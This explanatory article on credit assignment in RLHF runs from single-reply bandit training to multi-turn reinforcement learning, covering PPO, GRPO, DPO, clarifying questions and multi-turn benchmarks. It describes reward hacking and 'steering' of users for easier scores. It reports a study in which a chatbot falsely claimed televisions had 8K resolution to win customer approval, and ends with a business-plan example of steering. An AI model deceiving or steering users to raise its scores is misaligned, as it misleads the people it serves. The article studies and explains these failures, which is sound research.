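# From single-response bandit RLHF to multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models

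## How reinforcement learning assigns credit in a conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a language model's replies to train it. People compare replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and named RLHF as the method behind it.

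In single-response RLHF, the model answered one message, the answer received a score, and the exchange ended. More recent training often runs over whole conversations, or over jobs in which a model searches the web and edits code for dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. A score that arrives at the end can then reinforce something the model did near the beginning. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for that score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, links the difficulty of this problem to the length and complexity of the task. Once later scores count towards an earlier reply, a model can also gain by steering, which means changing the user or the conversation so that good scores come more easily, whether or not the user is better off.

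### From text predictor to assistant

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the reply ends. In reinforcement learning, any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions is called a policy, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. Reinforcement learning trains the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, to make some replies more likely and others less likely.

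A model trained only on web text makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about state governors, executive orders and the day of the week on which 2009 began.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard remedy, which has three steps. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. Next, people compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the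 reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well.

The reward model's numbers have a precise meaning. For each comparison, training minimises

−log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores therefore encodes the odds that a person would choose one reply over the other. A gap of zero is a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps matter. Adding ten points to every reply would leave every prediction as it was.

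The score is only a prediction of people's judgments, so a language model trained hard enough to raise it can find text that scores well but that people would dislike. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers intended. Developers limit it in part with a "KL penalty", which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with.

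### Return and advantage

Suppose someone tells an assistant that their kitchen tap drips. The assistant could ask whether the tap has one lever or two handles, or it could send a long list of possible causes. The person responds, the assistant replies again, and after three rounds the person leaves.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and the reply is the action. The state is everything the next turn depends on, including the transcript so far and things the model cannot see, such as how patient the user feels and how much they know about plumbing. A reward is a number that scores what has just happened. An episode is the whole exchange, from the opening message to the point after which no more rewards count toward it, and a trajectory is the full record of an episode.

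If we give each turn a made-up score, the question gets a low one at first because it hasn't helped anyone yet, but it leads to the right repair. The list scores higher at first because it looks more useful, but it leaves the person to guess.

| First reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.5 | Return, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.875 | 0.3 |
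| List | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given turn onwards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is 1, the rewards from every turn count in full, and the question has a much higher return than the list. When γ is 0, only the current turn's reward counts, and the list has the higher return. At 0.5, the two returns are nearly equal.

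Training uses an action's advantage rather than its raw return, because a return of 1.4 might be good in one state and poor in another. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action did than the average expected in the same state. Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from that state averaged over the actions the policy might take. If the model currently picks the question and the list equally often, the average at γ = 1 is 1.65, so the question has an advantage of +0.25 and the list −0.25, and training makes the question more likely. At γ = 0 the average is 0.45, so the question has an advantage of −0.15 and the list +0.15, and training makes the list more likely.

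The push itself is a multiplication:

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(reply | conversation so far).

The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that reply more probable. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and the step grows with the size of the advantage.

Most algorithms in use differ in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), uses the advantage to raise or lower an action's probability, but removes any gain from moving that probability more than a set fraction (20% in their best-scoring runs) from its value when the model produced the data. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in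 *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several replies to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO is appealing partly because it doesn't need a critic, the extra network that PPO normally uses to estimate V. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO instead calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its score with those of other answers to the same prompt. If two answers out of four are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one of the four is right, it gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns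 nothing from that prompt.

### One decision or several

The contextual bandit is the simplest learning problem that fits any part of this setting. The learner sees a context, picks an action, receives a reward and stops. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and actions are still called arms. The learner finds out the reward only for the action it picked, a restriction that *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) calls bandit feedback. A model that answered the dripping tap with a list never learns what reward the question would have received, unless the training procedure samples another reply.

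Single-reply RLHF is a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context and the reply is the action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formulates it as a decision process with a horizon of T = 1, where every reply leads to the same terminal state. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the model's reply. Training on mathematics usually has the same structure, although it does not use human preferences. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a contextual bandit in which an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

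A Markov decision process involves several decisions, and unlike in a bandit, each action helps determine the next state. When a user asks for help with a tap, a clarifying question leads them to explain what kind of tap it is, whereas a list of suggestions may irritate them or lead them to buy the wrong part. The objective is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards over the trajectory. The policy affects that sum both by earning rewards in the states it meets and by influencing which states it meets, while a bandit policy has only the first effect. A conversation is also *partially observable*, because the model has access to the transcript but not to the user's actual beliefs or mood. This makes credit harder to assign, since two users can type identical words and be in quite different states.

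Training on a long transcript can still be a bandit problem. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen et al., 2025) distinguishes multi-turn from single-turn settings by whether the next input depends on the model's reply. If developers take a stored chat of ten messages, have the model write the eleventh, and score only that message, the model takes one action and receives one reward, and its reply affects no later input. Multi-turn reinforcement learning, as the term is used here, begins when rewards from later turns of the same episode help to reinforce a reply.

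### Turns and tokens

The word "action" is ambiguous, which causes a good deal of confusion in the literature. It can mean a whole reply or each token in the reply, since the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Zhang puts a typical reply in early RLHF at around 500 tokens, and answers to hard competition problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000. Both meanings are legitimate. *REBEL* (2024), for instance, treats the entire sequence of tokens as a single arm of a bandit, so the number of arms grows exponentially with the length of the reply.

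The symbol γ can therefore mean different things in different papers. RLHF on single replies nearly always sets γ to 1. Lambert explains that the reward scores the reply as a whole, so discounting between tokens would reduce some tokens' credit for no good reason. Credit reaches back across all the tokens in the reply but not to other turns, because the episode ends with the reply. Lambert expects discounting to matter again when models take real steps in sequence, such as running code and then reacting to the output.

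Assigning credit within a reply is a separate problem. Standard GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, while PPO with a critic gives each token its own. In an example from Lambert's book, a reply earns a reward of 0.73, and the critic's estimate of that reward rises from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last. The advantage here is the reward minus the estimate, so the first token gets 0.28 and the last gets 0.

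For tasks with many turns, *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates the question of how much credit each reply deserves from the question of how to divide that credit among its tokens. *VETTA* (2026) gives figures for both from a text game set in a simulated household, where the model had to look at a book under a desk lamp. It went to the desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp, and these three turns received advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. Within the second turn, the word "take" was 0.180 above the turn's level and the word "from" was 0.695 below it. These adjustments are small compared with the turn's own advantage, and steering concerns how one reply affects later ones, so from here on an action is a whole reply, and horizons and discounts are measured in turns, unless tokens are mentioned explicitly.

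### Credit horizon and the judge's lookahead

The credit horizon is the number of turns after a reply within which a reward can still reinforce that reply. It cannot extend past the end of the episode, whatever the discount factor γ. Within the episode, γ sets how fast credit fades. A reward ten turns later counts for about 35% of its full value at a γ of 0.9 and about 90% at 0.99. Zhang cites one set-up in which a model fixing software took 64 turns on average. Over that distance, even a γ of 0.99 cuts the final reward roughly in half for the first turn. The credit horizon is zero turns if γ is 0 or if the episode ends after one reply.

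People often confuse the credit horizon with the judge's lookahead, which is how far ahead the person or model scoring a reply considers its consequences. In the tap example, an experienced plumber rating the first reply would know that nobody can name the right part without knowing the type of tap, and so might give the question 0.8 and the list 0.4. With γ set to 0, the credit horizon is zero, so the first reply gets no credit for rewards from the second or third turn. Training still reinforces the question, which has an advantage of +0.2, because the plumber considered the later turns when scoring it.

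Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) based the training method in *MONA* on this separation. The model learns from each action's immediate score alone, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0, but that score includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The model can still carry out long plans, provided the overseer could recognize how each step would help.

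A judge can also look ahead by simulating later turns. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) does this for ambiguous requests, which the model either answers directly or meets with a clarifying question. Simulated users respond to the question, and the model then gives its final answer. The preference goes to whichever first reply led to the answer the user expected, with ties going to the direct answer. The judge looks one extra turn ahead but still scores a single reply. It would not fit the method of Farquhar and colleagues, which requires the score to rest on a forecast rather than on what followed, even in simulation.

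How far ahead the judge looks and how long the credit horizon is can vary independently. In the table above, read at γ = 1, each turn was scored on its own merits, but each reply was credited with its own score plus all later scores. A judge's foresight covers only the consequences the judge thought of, whereas a long credit horizon gives credit for anything that raised later scores, including in ways no judge had in mind.

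## Early RLHF: one reply, one reward

In the tap example, the question that made the repair possible could receive credit for it. The RLHF behind the first chat assistants could not assign credit to earlier turns in this way, because every episode contained a single reply. Its developers specified single-reply episodes in their set-ups, although later readers have sometimes missed this.

### One prompt, one reply, end of episode

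*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2 and defined an episode as a pair (x, y) of a prompt and the model's continuation. In the style tasks, the prompt was a 32- to 64-token excerpt from a book, and the model added 24 tokens that were meant to sound cheerful or to describe the physical scene vividly. The reward model scored the result, and the next episode began with an unrelated excerpt. Training ran for 2 million episodes with the discount factor γ set to 1. Since an episode had no later turns, this only meant that each of the 24 tokens received full credit for the final score.

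For each style, people made only 5,000 choices, one for every 400 training episodes, picking the best of four continuations each time. The reward model learned from those choices and then scored the continuations during training. Evaluators preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), many of the same OpenAI researchers applied the method to Reddit posts, with summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. According to a footnote, the reward model scores only whole summaries, the episode ends when the summarizing model produces its end-of-text token, and the discount factor γ is 1.

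InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to whatever customers typed into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Ouyang and colleagues call the training set-up a "bandit environment", which "presents a random customer prompt and expects a response". The reward model scores the response and the episode ends. Prompts and replies could each run to 1,000 tokens, so a reply could be about 40 times as long as Ziegler's continuations, but each episode still had only one decision, if a whole reply counts as one. Training lasted 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times, always as a new episode.

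The symbol γ is a trap for anyone reading the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount, which amounts to a discount factor of 1, but their training objective does contain a γ:

objective = (reward − β × KL penalty) + γ × (log-probability of ordinary pretraining text).

Here γ is the weight on a second goal, keeping the model good at predicting the kind of text it first learned from. The researchers added this term because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension. They set γ to 27.8 for the main InstructGPT models and to 0 for a variant they called "PPO". A discount factor can't be 27.8, but the 0 could be misread as one, as if the variant ignored future rewards that the main models took into account, when neither had any future rewards to consider.

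### Conversations as fixed context

Anthropic's early assistant is a harder case because its data came from real conversations. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to chat with a model about any text-based task. At every turn, the worker chose between two possible replies and continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

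In the reinforcement learning that followed, each episode contained only one model reply. The main text makes it sound like multi-turn training, because it calls each response a "timestep" and a full conversation a "trajectory", with a single reward at the end. But the appendix explains that they cut each conversation off after a human message and used everything up to that point as the prompt. The model wrote one reply, of at most 128 tokens in most runs, and the reward model scored that reply based on the whole dialogue. They again set γ to 1.

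Earlier turns count as fixed context in this arrangement because of where they sit in the update. Suppose the prompt contains two earlier exchanges and the model is writing the third reply. The update is

A × ∇ log π(third reply | first two exchanges and the latest message).

The earlier replies appear only after the bar, alongside the user's words, so the update contains no term that would make them more or less likely. Often the model in training did not write them, since they came from whichever model the crowdworker was talking to. InstructGPT's chat prompts also treated earlier replies as input. One sample prompt contains a greeting, the AI's introduction of itself, and a remark from the human about feeling down, and the model writes the next line.

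The advantage also cancels whatever an earlier reply contributed. In the tap example, suppose an earlier reply in one stored transcript asked what kind of tap it was, and two sampled answers to the person's latest message score 0.9 and 0.7. In a second transcript, the earlier reply sent the long list, and two sampled answers score 0.4 and 0.2. If each answer is compared with its own group's average, as in GRPO, the better answer has an advantage of +0.1 and the worse one −0.1 in both transcripts. Asking the question raised both scores by 0.5, but subtracting the average removes that gain. Training on the final reply could still change how the model asks questions, because all its behaviour depends on the same parameters, but only as a side effect.

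The crowdworkers' choices also determined which conversations the model learned to continue. In the helpfulness chats they kept the better reply at each turn, so conversations tended to improve. In the red-teaming chats, where they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, they kept the more harmful reply, so later prompts continued conversations that had already turned harmful. Bai and colleagues believed this was one reason their models learned flat refusals and not the more skilful response of explaining the problem and dissuading the person. They partly corrected this by using more helpfulness prompts. If the model had produced the earlier turns itself, the conversations would have been different, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

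Bai and colleagues wanted to train the model on several replies per conversation, but wrote that this "requires a separate model that generates the human side of the conversation". They suggested training that model to imitate people's messages. They already used a language model to write human messages, which supplied 369,000 prompts in addition to 137,000 from the crowdworkers' data. Those prompts served only as starting points, whereas a simulated user would have to respond to what the assistant had just written.

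### Why training token by token is still a bandit

All these projects used PPO with the token as the action, so a 500-token reply involves 500 decisions. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that the problem still reduces to a bandit. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens, and the reward model gives its score only at the last token. The whole reply can therefore be treated as one action, taken from a starting state (the prompt) and leading to a terminal state.

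The algebra is short. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(reply | prompt) = log π(token 1 | prompt) + … + log π(token n | prompt and earlier tokens).

With γ at 1 and a single reward R at the end, the return from every token onwards is R. Adding up the token-level updates gives

R × ∇ log π(token 1 | …) + … + R × ∇ log π(token n | …) = R × ∇ log π(reply | prompt),

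which is the update for a bandit whose action is the whole reply. The KL penalty splits in the same way, because the log-ratio it uses for a reply is the sum of the log-ratios for the tokens. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise treats the one-step and token-level descriptions as compatible.

PPO's critic gives different tokens different advantages, but the goal is still a high score for the whole reply. Subtracting an estimate that depends only on the text so far makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction, which can help the model learn faster. The equivalence fails when text from another source, such as a user's message or a search result, arrives halfway through. The model's own tokens then no longer determine the next state, and the model has to learn how its words affect what comes back.

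### What "horizon" means with one final reward

The same ambiguity appears in *on learning to summarize*, a post on the forum LessWrong about OpenAI's summarisation work, in which the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone would need reinforcement learning here at all. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a person could mark "Canada" as the bad token, and training could lower its probability there. A commenter said this sounded like OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. The blogger agreed that some versions would look like that, but thought OpenAI's method had no "horizon" as such, because it gives rewards only at the end of an episode.

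The commenter was puzzled because they understood a horizon as the number of steps over which training has to assign credit, which would be the length of the text in OpenAI's case and 1 in the proposal. nostalgebraist replied that the horizon is a meaningful setting only when rewards arrive along the way, as in Atari games. When the only reward comes at the end, as in Go, there is no reason to make the horizon shorter than the episode. If OpenAI's horizon were shortened to one token and nothing else changed, the last token would get all the credit for the score, so the model would behave like the original until that token. The commenter accepted this.

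The early RLHF papers agreed on the mechanics from the start but differed over whether to call the length of the episode a horizon. For a single reply, the reward comes at the end, so credit covers every token. The same argument applies to longer episodes. If a conversation gets a single score when it ends, giving credit only to the later replies would leave the opening ones with no signal from that score.

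### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removed the reinforcement learning but kept the one-step problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective as Ziegler and InstructGPT's researchers: maximise the reward for a reply, minus β times the KL penalty. That objective has a known best solution,

π(reply | prompt) = π_ref(reply | prompt) × exp(r / β) / Z(prompt),

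where π_ref is the model before this training, r is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z would mean summing over every possible reply. Solving for r, however, gives

r = β log[π(reply | prompt) / π_ref(reply | prompt)] + β log Z(prompt),

and since only gaps between rewards matter for predicting a preference, the Z terms cancel when two replies answer the same prompt. The language model can then act as its own reward model. Training minimises

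−log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one, the reward gap is log 4, about 1.39. This corresponds to an 80% chance that a person would choose the preferred reply.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no reward model and no sampling of new replies during training. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's 170,000 transcripts, each ending in a pair of replies, and tested on conversations with a single exchange. On summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO is a simpler and sometimes better way to solve the one-reply problem, but it has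 no way to assign credit to earlier turns.

One of their proofs shows that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The one-step form discards this amount, which is harmless for separate prompts because the model does not affect which prompt it gets. In a conversation, the model's first two replies help determine the "prompt" at the third turn. The amount would then count towards those replies, and comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot reveal it.

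### Why developers stopped at one reply

RLHF for language models started with tasks that end after one output, such as summarisation, which is part of the reason early RLHF for chat rewarded single replies. Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both wrote that they followed the approach from the summarisation work, and they applied it to chat largely unchanged.

Using single replies also made human judgements easier to collect. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful. They showed four continuations together, so a person had to read the prompt only once. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine replies to each prompt, which produced from 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The replies can be compared this way because they share a prompt. Two whole conversations can diverge at the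 second message and end up on different subjects, so a judge would have to read both in full and decide how to compare them. Even for single replies, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

A second turn would also have needed someone to write the user's next message, and nobody could have hired people to do that for each of Ziegler's 2 million episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names the deterministic environment as the main appeal of the bandit form, because the model doesn't have to explore how the environment responds. Multi-turn training was harder, but builders of telephone booking systems had long used reinforcement learning over whole calls, usually with a short menu of actions such as asking for a date or confirming a destination. In 2016 Jiwei Li and co-authors trained a neural chatbot by having two copies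 talk to each other and rewarding replies for their effect on the rest of the simulated exchange.

The one-reply set-up also keeps training stable. Policy-gradient methods learn from sampled outcomes, so when the outcome of an action varies a lot, the updates are noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying λ, a PPO setting that controls how much the update relies on the critic's estimates instead of the actual rewards. Relying on the critic reduces noise but introduces the critic's errors. Training reward was highest when the update used only the actual rewards, and fell steadily as the critic's share grew. They also turned off PPO's limit on the size of each update and found no harm, since the limit had applied less than 5% of the time.

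They then replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method that treats the whole reply as one action, and with a variant that compares each reply with others sampled for the same prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the variant's summaries beat the reference summaries 77.9% of the time when it sampled four replies per prompt, against 67.6% for PPO. On one dialogue test, the win rates were 64.1% for the variant and 32.0% for PPO. PPO's replies there averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for the variant, so some of that gap may reflect a PPO run that went badly, and the λ result is better evidence that noise was a minor problem.

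Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the low noise to a stable environment and a model that already writes well when training starts, so it puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. Their evidence came years after the first RLHF models, so it helps explain why the design worked more than why anyone chose it. They add that in a highly random environment it can be worth accepting the critic's errors to reduce the noise. Conversations with a person are random in this way, since the same reply can lead to thanks, a complaint or a change of subject.

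## What one-reply training leaves out and what it rules out

Ending the episode after one reply made training stable and reduced the compute it needed. It also meant that a reply's later effects on the conversation could not change its score unless the judge had foreseen them. As a result, this training fails to teach some useful habits, but it also removes an incentive to learn some harmful ones.

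### Clarifying questions

The standard example of missing credit is the clarifying question. In the tap example, the later scores that made asking worthwhile arrive only after a one-reply episode has ended. The plumber could foresee them and rated the question highly, so one-reply training under-rewards a good question only when the judge also fails to consider later turns.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi point out that annotators usually see only the conversation so far when they rank candidates for the next message. They suspect that this makes it hard for most annotators to judge what a clarifying question would be worth, so a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning can look better. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini both answered an ambiguous query about "football" as if the word had only one meaning.

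One test of a longer lookahead used real Google queries for which several people had marked answers, and treated each distinct answer as a separate simulated user who wanted it. A clarifying question's score is the share of these users who get their answer after responding to it. For a query with four possible answers, a question that gets three of the four users to theirs scores 0.75, while a direct answer that suits only one scores 0.25.

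They first trained three small open models to ask clarifying questions by imitation, then used DPO to make them favour the questions that scored well. For comparison, they ran the same DPO step with preferences from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Of the 1,960 test queries, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and are high only if a model finds most of the acceptable answers and gives few wrong ones.

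| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, plus simulated next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply reward model helped Llama 2, made little difference to Gemma and slightly lowered Llama 3's score. Judging questions by the simulated next turn raised all three models' scores by 5 to 7 points.

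Those models always asked a question, so the comparison only concerns which question to ask. Simulated next turns helped less for models trained to choose between asking and answering. Llama 2 went from 21.3 to 24.3 and Llama 3 from 28.2 to 29.1. Both scored well below the models that always asked, but they also took up less of the user's time. The results support looking a turn ahead, but they don't test the explanation about human labellers, because the comparison involved none.

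### Covariate shift

Another problem with one-reply training is covariate shift, already seen in Anthropic's crowdworker chats. The model trains on stored transcripts, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier replies.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, state the problem formally. If x is the stored conversation up to the last user message and y is the final reply, one-reply training aims to maximise

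E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the stored dataset D and y from the model π.

In training, x comes from D, but when people use the model, x comes from the conversations that π produces, which Gao and colleagues write as d^π. A model that does well on average over D can do badly on average over d^π.

Suppose 95% of the stored transcripts are free of mistakes and 5% contain a wrong assumption in an earlier reply. The model scores 0.9 when it continues a clean transcript and 0.3 when it continues a flawed one, so its average in training is 0.87. Now suppose its own earlier replies contain a wrong assumption in 40% of conversations. Its average in use is then 0.66, although its final replies are no worse in either kind of conversation. The model also got little practice at recovering from mistakes during training, because few transcripts contained any.

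Covariate shift and missing credit are separate problems. Having the current model write the earlier turns would remove the covariate shift, but if training still reinforced only the last reply, the clarifying question would get no credit. Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, addresses both problems.

### Getting lost in conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce, measures how well models cope with conversations that they have partly written themselves. It splits instructions from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one message at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will probably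 say 3 hours, and must revise this to 5 when it learns that Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces rather than all at once. The 39% is an average of proportional losses, so GPT-4.1's fall from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries counts as 50%. GPT-4o's average over the six tasks fell from about 73 points out of 100 to about 45.

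Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop in performance. The scoring also favoured the long conversations, since Laban and colleagues gave a model credit for its best attempt at any turn. The models' best runs were only about 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to what they had written.

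When the conversation ended with a message that repeated all the pieces, GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9 when the same list opened a fresh conversation. GPT-4o had the same information in both cases, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered its score.

Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on them and found that the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

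*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) ran the same benchmark later in the year. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and GPT-4o lost 19. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, both newer than GPT-4o, lost 21 and 22. These losses can't be compared directly with the 39%, because they are absolute gaps and count only the final answer. The set-up also makes a large difference, since GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original test and 19 in this one.

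The same researchers tested whether a model's own replies cause the trouble. They replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failures became successes, while 15% of the successes became failures. The average gain was only 2.7 points because the effect varied a lot by task. Calls to software tools improved by 22 points, but code got 13 points worse, perhaps because a coding model often needs its earlier draft. The replay also can't capture the different messages a real user would have written in response to "Acknowledged."

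Everyday conversations may suffer less. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that, in real multi-turn chats, cutting the model's earlier replies down to one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its answers unchanged. More than a third of the users' messages made sense without earlier context. But the paper also found cases of "context pollution", in which an error in one reply carried over into later ones.

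It is less clear how much one-reply training causes any of this. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, noted a gap between most training data and the way people use the models when it gave the paper by Laban and colleagues an outstanding-paper award. But the paper's benchmark compares finished products, whose developers trained them in many ways, and does not vary the training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes them to mean, and argue that the models can do the tasks. That would fit with a lack of training in asking clarifying questions.

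Extending credit across several turns is also not enough to fix the fault. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced the performance loss by training over whole simulated conversations, but they warn that rewarding only a correct final answer would encourage the model to guess at every turn. They therefore also rewarded it for declining to answer when it lacked information.

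### Judges who rate before the outcome

A judge with a short lookahead may also reward replies that only look good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated shop. The chatbot has a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer, played by another language model, can't see the features and relies on the chatbot. After reading its advice, the customer buys one product or nothing, and rates the service.

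Liang and colleagues separately measured how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spends $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scores 0.8.

They first trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on judgements that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' actual results got worse, until the average result fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the options had it when neither did.

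The judge's verdict depends on what they expect from the purchase, and the chatbot's advice helps form that expectation. The customer's disappointment would correct the verdict, but it comes after the episode has ended, so one-reply training misses late evidence that a reply was bad as well as late evidence that it was good.

In hindsight simulation, Liang and colleagues' remedy, the judge sees a simulated outcome before comparing two pieces of advice. Another language model, which does not see the conversation, simulates what happens after the purchase, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement. The chatbot can therefore raise the customer's hopes but can't change the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote.

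With hindsight training, customers' satisfaction and results rose together, and the results ended up positive. When a customer asked for an 8K television, the chatbot now said that none of the options had that resolution. Although this training used only the shop, it also made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, a general test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Training on immediate ratings made the model less truthful than before training. A study with real people also reported better results and higher satisfaction. The shop is an easy case, though, because a table lists everything that matters about a purchase. Simulating what happens after someone takes advice about a career or an illness would be much harder.

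Hindsight simulation lengthens the judge's lookahead but leaves the credit horizon at zero. The advice is still the only action that training reinforces, and the purchase only helps the judge decide which advice was better. If the customer came back to ask about a refund, the score for the chatbot's answer would not count towards the original advice.

### Why one-step credit gives no reason to steer

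The fixed dataset D also has an advantage. The model's replies don't change D, so the model can raise its average score only by replying better, not by arranging to get easier prompts. If the model also gets credit for later turns, it can raise its score by steering the conversation toward easier prompts.

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan. One reply lists the plan's weaknesses, and the user then asks a difficult question about costs. Another reply seems just as good but adds that costs can wait, so the user asks for a slogan. Both replies score 0.7, but the model's next reply scores 0.5 on the cost question and 0.9 on the slogan.

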